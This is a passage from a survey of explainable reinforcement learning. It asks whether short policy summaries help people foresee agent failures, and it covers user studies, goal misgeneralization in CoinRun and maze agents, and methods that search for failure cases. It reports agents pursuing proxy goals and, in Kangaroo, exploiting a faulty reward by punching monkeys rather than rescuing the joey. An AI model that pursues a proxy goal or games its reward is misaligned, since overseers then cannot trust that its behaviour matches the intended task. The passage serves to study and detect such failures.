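*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clearer success. Participants watched part of an agent's trajectory, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with the new method's explanations than with none or with two simpler kinds (odds ratios between 4 and 18). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the method's explanations and those written by human experts. But each explanation came with the same trajectory whose next action people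 had to predict, so the study doesn't show that they could apply an explanation to a different situation.

Testing whether people can predict an agent's actions also reveals little about whether they can predict its failures if the agent never fails. The robots in Narayan's study always took the best path, so there were no mistakes to foresee, and anyone who understood their rewards could predict their actions by solving the task. Even so, Narayan notes that people's performance seems to stop improving with more nuanced policies, despite the various teaching methods researchers have tried.

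### Saying where a player needs practice

Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to asking about failures. They showed people summaries of three Frogger agents and asked them in which parts of the game each agent needed more practice.

One agent was tuned to play well and reached level 4.6 on average. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and reached only level 2. The third lost 10,000 points if it died in the river, twice what it could earn by getting across. It learned to stay out of the water and never finished the first level.

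Sequeira and Gervasio chose clips by several properties of a state, which they call interestingness elements. One is how often the agent visited the state. Another is whether the state is a low or high point, with a value no higher or no lower than that of any state that could come next. A third is the entropy of the agent's choices, divided by the highest entropy possible with $N$ actions:

$$\xi(s) = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_a \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)\,\ln \hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$$

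Here $\hat{\pi}(a \mid s)$ is the share of visits to state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. A frog with four possible moves would score about 0.41 out of 1 if it jumped up three times out of four and jumped left the rest of the time.

The researchers made 11 kinds of summary from these elements, recruited 82 people and analyzed responses from 77 of them. Each person saw six kinds of summary, with videos of all three agents side by side, and believed the agents were human players. The researchers then compared where people thought each agent needed practice with where it had died. In the table, 0 means the two distributions were identical and 1 means they were as different as possible.

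| Clips shown | Tuned agent | Overcautious agent | Agent that avoids water |
|---|---|---|---|
| High points | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Low points | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Rare states | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and rare states | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.61 |

A mixture of frequent and rare states worked best overall. Adding more kinds of clip didn't help, and Sequeira and Gervasio think the extra variety may have confused people. No summary worked well for the agent that avoided water. People thought it needed practice everywhere, although its real difficulty was jumping onto the logs.

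But the answer key was wrong for this agent. It was based on the number of deaths in each part of the game, and the agent never died in the river because it never went in. Someone who correctly said the agent needed practice on the river would have lost marks. The key also left out lives that agents lost by running out of moves. These made up 40% of the lives lost by the agent that avoided water and 70% of those lost by the overcautious one.

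The study also lacked comparison groups that saw random clips or no clips. The tuned agent lost 69% of its lives in the river, and people may have assumed that the river is the hard part of Frogger without learning it from the clips.

### Starting from unfamiliar rooms

A driver most needs to foresee failures on roads unlike those in the clips. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a gridworld of four connected rooms. In this method, a second policy steers the agent somewhere it wouldn't normally go. The agent's own policy then takes over again, and the viewer sees what the agent does from there.

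Participants watched ten random trajectories, ten that contained critical states, or ten from the new method. In one task, they saw the agent start in a room where it usually failed and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In another, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal from various rooms.

| Trajectories shown | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure correctly |
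|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar starting points | 36% | 69% |

With ten people in each group, the new method was significantly better at helping people choose the right video. Still, 36% correct is barely above the 33% expected from guessing, even though these people had seen the agent act in that part of the grid.

The other two groups did much worse than guessing. They had seen the agent start only in the room where it usually succeeded, so they probably expected it to succeed again, and one of the wrong videos always showed it succeeding. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere. Critical states from familiar situations seem to have given people false expectations about an unfamiliar one.

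The groups, with 17 to 21 people each, did not differ significantly in how well they predicted success or failure. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

### Finding what triggers a fault

People might do better if they could choose what to watch. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a system that searches recorded clips of an agent for situations that a user describes with drop-down menus. The user chooses how a clip should begin and end and what should happen in between. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and finishes in lane 4. The program translates this into a logical formula:

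$$\text{lane 1} \,\land\, \text{behind} \,\land\, F\,\lnot\text{behind} \,\land\, F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

In temporal logic queries, $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". In a test, 40 people with no training in logic answered six questions about what such queries mean. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions.

Amitai and colleagues then asked 13 graduate students to work out what triggered a planted fault in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. All the students watched two clips of the fault and guessed its trigger. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, while the other five could watch up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 3.

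| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before investigating | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score afterwards | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| People who finally named the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Three of the five people using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV first considered the right trigger and then gave it up for a vaguer one. They couldn't ask for the clips that would have tested their idea. One said that even 100 videos of the same behavior wouldn't help, because they needed a way to refute the idea. Users also complained that the clips often showed the moments just before a crash but not what had caused it.

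Thirteen people are too few to show that ASQ-IT works better, especially since the groups began with such different scores. Its menus also happened to include the two conditions that triggered the fault. They had no option for speed, so a user could not have searched for a fault that occurred only above a certain speed.

More importantly, the participants knew that the car had a fault and had already seen it, so they were explaining a failure rather than predicting one. A driver with no reason to suspect a problem with cyclists may never search for clips of them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also asked its 70 participants to identify the causes of failures that had already happened.

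### How studies can overstate understanding

Many studies ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation, but satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with empty ones that only sounded relevant. People who received the useful ones scored significantly higher on puzzles, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found the same pattern when people had to choose the best age to claim Social Security. In the study by Solomon and colleagues, satisfaction was also almost the same for scenes that helped people reject harmful updates (4.90) and scenes that didn't (4.98).

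Confidence can also be misleading. When Towers and colleagues described an agent's next action in words, the more confident people were about its goal, the less often they were right. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such ratings reveal only people's opinions. They want researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation, such as find an agent's faults or work with the agent.

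Accuracy can also mislead if failures are rare. Suppose a driver sees 100 new scenes and her car will fail in 20 of them.

| Her answers | Correct | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "it will succeed" | 80% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 |
| Always "it will fail" | 20% | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 |
| Usually tells the scenes apart | 78% | 14 of 20 | 16 of 80 |

Someone who always predicts success gets the highest accuracy but catches no failures. A better score is the share of failures caught minus the share of successes mistaken for failures. The two people who always give the same answer score 0, and the one who can usually tell the scenes apart scores $0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$.

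Another weakness is that researchers often build the agents to differ in obvious ways, such as by making one avoid water or another try to crash. Faults that arise by accident may be much less consistent. The agents also operate in very simple environments. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied one popular kind of explanation, which shows how a state would have to change for the agent to act differently, only in settings such as gridworlds and Atari games.

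Most participants are online workers who have never seen the agent before and have little reason to study it. Amitai and colleagues chose graduate students for their fault-finding study partly because online workers want to finish quickly. A driver whose life depends on the car might pay more attention, but she may also have to remember what she learned for months, while most participants answer questions within minutes of seeing the summary.

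### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would use agents whose faults arose in ordinary training. The researchers would run each agent many thousands of times to find where it fails, and would withhold these results from the program that makes the summaries. They would also include some agents with no serious faults, to see whether summaries merely make people suspicious of every agent.

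They would then randomly divide people into four groups with equal time to study an agent. One group would receive only the agent's success rate, another random clips, another the summary being tested, and the last a plain list of the agent's known failures. The first group's scores would show how well people can guess without seeing the agent, and the last group's scores would show how well they can do when given the answers. If even the last group did badly, the test would probably be too hard.

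Before seeing any test scenes, which might give them hints, participants would write down where they expected the agent to fail. They would then see pairs of similar new scenes, only one of which leads to a failure, and predict the agent's action and whether it would succeed. The researchers would make several summaries of each agent so that the results would not depend on one unusually helpful video. They would repeat the questions a few weeks later. They would also let participants take control at a small cost, as Menkes and colleagues did, to find out whether those who foresee a failure also step in.

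## Why a short summary can miss failures

A driver can study every clip in a summary and still not learn that her car overlooks cyclists at dusk. The reasons form an argument with four premises:

1. The scenes come from states that the agent reached in simulation.
2. A program ranks those states by the agent's own values, which can be wrong exactly where the agent fails.
3. The viewer has to extrapolate from a few scenes to all the situations she hasn't seen.
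4. Agents with different goals can act alike in every scene she sees.

The first two premises explain how a summary can leave out a failure, and the other two explain why the viewer may not notice. If all four hold, a summary that shows no failures is only weak evidence that an agent is safe. The argument doesn't apply to failures that happen all the time. In Amir and Amir's Pac-Man study, for example, viewers saw a ghost catch the weakest agent and judged it accordingly.

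### Rare failures and failures that never come up

If an agent fails in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ simulated episodes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table gives this chance for 50 episodes, the number Amir and Amir used to make a summary.

| How often the agent fails | Chance of a failure in 50 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 episodes | 39.5% | about 300 |
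| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | about 30,000 |
| only in situations the simulator never produces | 0% | no number is enough |

Suppose the driver thinks there is a 10% chance that her car has a fault that causes a crash on one trip in 10,000. If 50 simulated trips go well, she should lower her estimate only to 9.96%.

More simulation helps with rare failures, but the amount needed can be impractical. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) gives an example in which failures are so serious that an agent does more harm than good if it fails more than once in 100 million miles. At that rate, testers would need to simulate about 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. In the paper's experiments, reliably finding a single failure by random testing could take more resources than training the agent, though a directed search needed far fewer attempts.

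A failure that occurs in simulation can still be left out of the summary. If a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes, 30,000 episodes would contain only three on average. The summary has five places, which could all go to important moments from other episodes.

If a simulator has no cyclists, sampling more situations from it won't show how a self-driving car behaves around them. Cyclists would be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the car's training or in the simulations behind the summary. Agents can do badly in such situations even when the task gets easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games, most of them simpler than the originals. In one, the player has to cross a road where the cars stand still. Every type of agent scored significantly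 lower on the altered games overall, although one type still averaged above the level of human experts. Human players adapted far better in a study with 128 people. A summary made from the original games could not have shown the agents' weaknesses.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

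In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested another team's agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it moved skillfully but followed the partner from one penalty to the next. It did much worse than an agent acting at random, although it could observe its own rewards.

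Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her joey, but punching monkeys earns more points. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) found that agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys. These agents score well on a faulty reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly in the new situation even by its training reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction for general-purpose AI.

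To define the problem formally, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for the agent's trajectory $\tau$. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is how likely the trajectory would be if the agent were pursuing a goal, averaged over many possible goals. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is how likely it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward in the new environment while, on average,

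$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They tried this on gridworld paths they had constructed. A path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a mostly random path had a probability of about 7%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't say how little reward counts as low. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little more training.

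Viewers can easily recognize an agent that is stuck, but one that heads skillfully for the wrong place may impress them. Making the agent more capable may not fix this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with a better model of its environment may simply plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the right end. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

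An agent that runs through a level often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested several agents on 50,000 levels in which the coins had been moved.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Only moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin always at the right end | 59.13% |
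| Armstrong and colleagues' method, pursuing two possible goals | 65.42% |
| The same method after a person picks the right goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than one that ignored the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference arose simply because the ordinary agent was better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also saw it jump repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Shah and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which is strong evidence that it was not looking for the coin.

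Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

### Why a summary of this agent would look flawless

None of these researchers made a policy summary of a CoinRun agent, but their results suggest how one could miss the failure. If HIGHLIGHTS ran its simulations on the training levels, where the coin is always at the right end, its five clips would show the agent jumping over monsters and saws and perhaps collecting a coin. Clips of an agent that had learned to seek the coin would show the same behavior.

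Suppose the simulator does move the coin in some levels. HIGHLIGHTS needs Q-values, which this agent doesn't have, but the agent does have a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state during training. A program could rate an action by the critic's value for the state that action leads to. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images with and without a coin. The values were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

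Suppose the critic values the end of the level as if the coin were always there. The agent is 60 steps from the end, and $\gamma = 0.999$, as in the experiment. In one level a saw is ahead, and in another the agent has just jumped over the coin, which is now one step behind the agent.

| Situation | Action | Value according to the critic | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw ahead, coin at the end | jump | 9.43 | 9.43 |
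| Saw ahead, coin at the end | run into the saw | 0 | 0 |
| Coin one step behind | keep going right | 9.43 | 0 |
| Coin one step behind | step back | 9.41 | 10 |

The critic's values give the saw an importance of 9.43 and the missed coin 0.02. The correct importance of the missed coin is 10, but the critic's values would rank this mistake, the agent's worst, near the bottom. If the coin were two steps behind, there would be no gap even between correct Q-values, because the agent's policy would turn right again after one step back, before reaching the coin.

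The critic's values may not match the agent's wrong goal. In another test, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there. A program that ranks scenes by the critic's values would rank them by a goal the agent doesn't pursue.

A summary might still reveal the problem by luck. A clip of the agent jumping over a saw also shows the steps before and after, and an attentive viewer might see the agent run past a coin. But she would have to be looking for this, and people tend to assume that agents have sensible goals. When Towers and colleagues gave people a description of a Pac-Man agent's next action and asked them to choose its goal, people chose surviving or eating dots in 255 of 400 cases, although the agent had one of these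 goals in only 200. The researchers suspect that people preferred these answers to the idea that an agent was trying to lose a life.

Careful reasoning would not help a viewer who saw only the training levels. If $R$ is the intended reward, $R'$ is the reward the agent seems to pursue, and $\pi^R$ and $\pi^{R'}$ are the best policies for each, Armstrong and colleagues describe the agent's policy $\pi$ as follows:

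$$\pi \approx \pi^{R'} \approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ in training}, \qquad \pi \approx \pi^{R'} \not\approx \pi^{R} \;\text{ in the new environment}$$

In training, the coin is always at the right end, so clips from training can't show whether the agent has learned to go to the coin or to the right end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same ambiguity in a proof. If two objectives have the same best policies in every training situation but differ sharply elsewhere, training for one can produce a capable agent that pursues the other.

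### When agents learn the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues identify two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and there has to be a proxy goal that correlates with the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions, so the goal an agent learns depends largely on which is easier to learn.

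Whether an agent learns the intended goal or a similar one also depends on how often the two conflict in training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied this with simulated mice in mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one task, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so a mouse can do well by always going there. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of levels and is worth 1 point, this mouse loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the best possible average score could therefore produce such a mouse.

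Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy goal. In two of the three tasks, this happened until about 10% of the levels separated the proxy goal from the intended one, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent it. A wrong goal can therefore persist through training even when situations that would reveal it are fairly common. If such situations occur in 1% of simulated episodes, a sample of about 300 would probably include one, but a ranking based on the agent's value estimates might still leave it out of the summary.

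The researchers' remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret. Regret in a level $\theta$ is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so the program shows it more of those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret would lose at most $\varepsilon$ of the achievable reward under any mix of the levels. The proof assumes that the training reward is correct in every level.

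The most advanced version worked in all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. But it calculated regret exactly by solving every level, which is rarely possible outside such small mazes. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training on one task. The methods also failed when no training level separated the goals, unless the program could create such levels.

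Another approach is to let the agent ask a supervisor for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) found that this can reduce the problem, but the agents often asked only after they had made mistakes.

Knowing how an agent was trained may reveal more about its goal than watching it in familiar situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain shape and color in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with shapes or colors it had never seen. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. In 89.73% of pairs, scores based on an agent's other choices correctly predicted which object it would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than color, and preferences from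 the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behavior from the training history alone. These were small agents in simple mazes, but a driver might be able to learn from a car's training record about habits that no ordinary drive would show.

### Do other explanations avoid the problem?

The second premise, that the agent's own values determine which scenes get in, may not hold for methods that choose more varied scenes. Sequeira and Gervasio's summaries can include states that the agent rarely visits, which might catch a moved coin. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is less promising because it still ranks similar states by importance. If two CoinRun screens differ only in the position of a small coin, it may count them as near-duplicates and keep the one with the higher importance score. Both methods can show only situations that come up in the simulator.

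Frost and colleagues challenge the first premise by steering the agent into unfamiliar states before recording it. However, steering can only reach states that exist in the simulated level. If the coin is always at the right end, the recordings cannot show what the agent does when the coin is elsewhere.

Machine teaching responds to the third premise by choosing examples from which the viewer should extrapolate correctly. A program that included both "get the coin" and "go right" as possible goals would search for a level with a moved coin, which is what the viewer needs to see. But Huang, Held and colleagues' method shows the best behavior for the intended reward, so the example would show an agent fetching the moved coin, which the real agent doesn't do. The method would expose the fault only if the program recorded the trained agent in that level instead.

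A graph of all the sampled states weakens the second and third premises, because it doesn't rank scenes and leaves the reader less to extrapolate. It could include a rare failure that a five-clip summary would leave out, as long as it doesn't merge the failure with ordinary states. It doesn't weaken the first premise, because if the coin is always at the right end, APG Gen can't split any group by the coin's position, and the graph will fit both goals equally well.

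Reward decomposition challenges the fourth premise, since two agents that act alike may expect different kinds of reward. It would help distinguish a car that passes a truck to save time from one that passes it for safety. But CoinRun has only one kind of reward, so a chart would have a single bar for each action, labeled "coin". The critic suggests that this bar would be high near the end of the level even without a coin. Someone who saw that chart in a level with a moved coin could discover the fault, but the training levels would never produce such a chart.

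The most successful solution is to read the agent's rule instead of watching its behavior, because the rule also covers situations that nobody has simulated. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which trains a decision tree as the policy. In one gridworld, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, but its tree showed that it had only learned to follow the wall and avoid lava. As the researchers expected, it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Training on random layouts fixed the problem.

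Delfosse and colleagues found a similar fault in Pong. The tree for their agent compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The opponent follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of over 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent's score fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary neural-network agents, although saliency maps had highlighted the relevant objects, the ball and both paddles. Removing the opponent from the tree-based agent's input before training produced an agent that could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

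Reading the rule works only if the tree is small and its features make sense to people. Restricting an agent to such a tree can also lower its performance. On LunarLander, SYMPOL's trees averaged a reward of −57, compared with 241 for a neural network. Blüml and colleagues argue that when nobody can read an agent's rules, the only way to show clearly that it relies on such shortcuts is to change the environment and see how it behaves.

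## Searching for situations in which the agent fails

Blüml and colleagues designed their altered Atari games by hand, which works when people already suspect what might go wrong but can miss failures nobody has thought of. Researchers have therefore written programs that vary the agent's starting state or environment until the agent does something bad, surprising or of a kind that the user has specified. A person then reviews what the program found. Frost and colleagues also put their agent in unfamiliar states, but their method doesn't search specifically for failures.

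Let $x$ be the situation in which a test starts, such as the shape of the road, and let $Z$ be everything left to chance. The result $c(x,Z)$ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure from $x$ is

$$f_*(x) = \Pr\big(c(x,Z) = 1\big)$$

A tester who knew $f_*$ could find a failure fastest by repeatedly running the agent from the situation where $f_*$ is highest. In practice, the tester has to estimate $f_*$, and a good agent produces very few failures to learn from.

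### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stay on its feet. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell only once in about 110,000 episodes. Earlier in training it had fallen far more often, so the researchers used those earlier falls to predict the later ones:

1. During training, record each episode's starting situation, whether the agent failed, and how far training had progressed.
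2. Train a neural network to predict failure from the situation and the stage of training.
3. Draw a batch of ordinary starting situations and run the final agent only from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
4. Repeat with new batches until the agent fails.

They also tested agents that drove on randomly generated race tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure, across five agents per task.

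| Task | Random situations | Chosen by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was still 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method, replaying the situations that had caused failures in training, took about 10,000 episodes for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those situations, though it still fell in others.

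The predictor only has to rank situations by how likely the final agent is to fail in them, so it can overestimate every probability by the same factor. But it needs the weaker agents to have failed in similar situations. If a car learned to squeeze past cyclists only late in training, the earlier records would not show this behavior. Uesato and colleagues also restricted the search to situations that the ordinary simulator could produce. Their method makes rare failures much easier to find, but if the simulator always put the coin in CoinRun at the right end, the method would never test the agent with the coin elsewhere.

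A search can find weaknesses even in very strong agents. Researchers have trained opponents that lose to ordinary amateurs at Go but regularly beat programs far stronger than any human, by leading the programs into positions they misjudge.

### Working out the real failure rate

A search for failures picks situations where the agent is likely to fail, so the share of its tests that end in failure is much higher than the agent's normal failure rate. Importance sampling corrects this by giving less weight to situations that the search picked more often than they would normally occur.

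Take the car that crashes on one trip in 1,000, always because it overlooks a cyclist at dusk. Suppose that 1% of trips involve such a cyclist and the car crashes on a tenth of them. A tester runs 100 trips and puts a cyclist at dusk in half of them, so about five end in a crash. The raw failure rate is 5%, which is 50 times too high. Because these trips are 50 times as common in the test as on the road, each crash gets a weight of $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$:

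$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, c_i = \frac{5 \times 0.02}{100} = 0.001$$

The estimate is correct, whereas 100 random trips would most likely have contained no crash at all.

The correction works less well if the tester has overlooked another fault. Suppose the car also crashes on one in 500 of its other trips, which makes its real failure rate about 0.3%. There is a 90% chance that all 50 of the other trips in the test go well, which would leave the estimate at around 0.1%. A single crash among them would have a weight of $0.99/0.5 = 1.98$ and raise the estimate to about 2.1%.

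Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least if the tester picks each situation in proportion to how often it normally occurs, multiplied by the square root of the agent's probability of failing in it. When they used their predictor to pick situations this way, they needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the numbers were 15,000 and 510,000. To guard against a bad predictor, they suggest also running random tests and relying on those if the agent fails several of them, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

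They also used the method to choose the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. Under random testing, 36 of the agents never fell, so those tests could not rank the 36. Testing with the predictor soon showed which agents were weaker, and the agent they chose this way was over three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

### Generating scenes that the agent rates as bad

Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search through images that a neural network generates. This lets them reach scenes that never came up in the recordings. Their method works as follows:

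1. Record 10,000 screens while the agent plays.
2. Train a network to compress each screen into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the screen from the list.
3. Choose a target, such as a scene in which even the best action has a low Q-value.
4. Start from a random list $x$ and adjust it gradually to minimize

$$E(x) = T\big(A(g(x))\big) + \alpha R(x)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the image built from the list, and $A$ gives the agent's Q-values for that image. $T$ is low when these values meet the target, and $R$ is low when the list resembles those of real screens. Without $R$ and the image network, the search produced meaningless patterns to which the agent happened to respond strongly. One possible target is a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to measure importance.

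An ordinary image network tends to leave out small objects when it rebuilds a game screen. When a Pong agent played from rebuilt screens, its score fell from 14 to −8, probably because the ball was missing. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the pixels that most influenced the agent, and penalized rebuilt screens that the agent rated differently from the originals. The Pong agent then scored 14 again. In Q*bert, however, the agent scored only about half as much from rebuilt screens as from real ones, so some generated scenes may lack details that matter.

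The method exposed a fault in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The researchers generated scenes in which the agent gave a high value to each action in turn. Many of these scenes showed very low oxygen regardless of the action, although the only sensible action would be to go up. When the researchers watched the agent play, they found that it mostly died of suffocation.

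The researchers then trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. Scenes in which the car expected little future reward showed traffic lights, intersections and other cars, but never a person about to be hit. They concluded that the car didn't recognize the danger to pedestrians. In a second simulator, where pedestrians looked at their phones while crossing, the car ran them over.

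Like HIGHLIGHTS, this search relies on the agent's own values, so it can't show a danger that those values don't reflect. A reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Rupprecht and colleagues knew what the training environment lacked because they had designed it, but other viewers might not notice, judging by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues' Pong study.

### Likely situations with a chosen behavior

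The worst situation a program can find may be one the user will never meet. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, give the example of a self-driving car that swerves violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. Someone who will use the car only in New York City would learn more from seeing a milder swerve at low speed when a pedestrian steps toward the car.

Their method favors situations that are both likely and show the behavior the user has asked about. For a robot that always acts the same way in the same situation $t$, it samples from

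$$p(t \mid \hat{b} = b^*) \;\propto\; \pi(t)\; p(\hat{b} = b^* \mid t)$$

Here the prior $\pi(t)$ is how likely situation $t$ is to occur in the environment where the robot will work. The second factor is high when the robot's behavior in $t$ is close to the target behavior $b^*$, such as a sharp swerve. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Situation | How likely it is | Match with "swerves sharply" | Product |
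|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animal on the road | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Pedestrian steps toward the car | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Empty road | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

The program would show pedestrians 50 times as often as farm animals, and empty roads hardly ever.

There are usually too many situations to list, so the program moves from one to the next by making small changes. After each change, it runs the robot and calculates the new product. It always accepts a change that raises the product, and it accepts a change that halves the product half of the time. After enough steps, it visits each situation about as often as the formula requires. Zhou and colleagues ran 10,000 steps, which generally took one to three hours, and discarded the first half.

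A simpler approach would be to run the robot in many random situations and keep the most extreme runs. Zhou and colleagues found that the selected runs barely showed the behavior when there were too few to choose from, but became more alike as the number grew, because they clustered around a single extreme. The similarity cutoff in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV is meant to prevent this kind of repetition.

In one test, a robot arm with a hand-designed controller had to reach under a table divider. It succeeded less than 15% of the time. The researchers sampled its most successful attempts and saw that all the targets were on the left. On the right, the arm's elbow or forearm could get stuck on the divider. Keeping the arm further from the divider greatly improved its success rate. A controller trained by reinforcement learning already handled both sides well.

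The same group had first developed the idea for image classifiers. In *Bayes-TrEx*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found a scene of cubes and cylinders that a classifier was 97.1% sure contained a sphere. When they removed one small red cylinder, the classifier's confidence fell to 0.1%. They warn that users may trust a system too much if the search finds no bad examples, even though the system may still have faults.

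### Testing when rewards give no clue

Software testers often improve a test step by step, keeping the changes that bring it closer to a failure. With a good agent, it may be hard to tell which changes do this. Lin, Meng and Zheng point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) that in Cart Pole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, every successful run earns the same reward.

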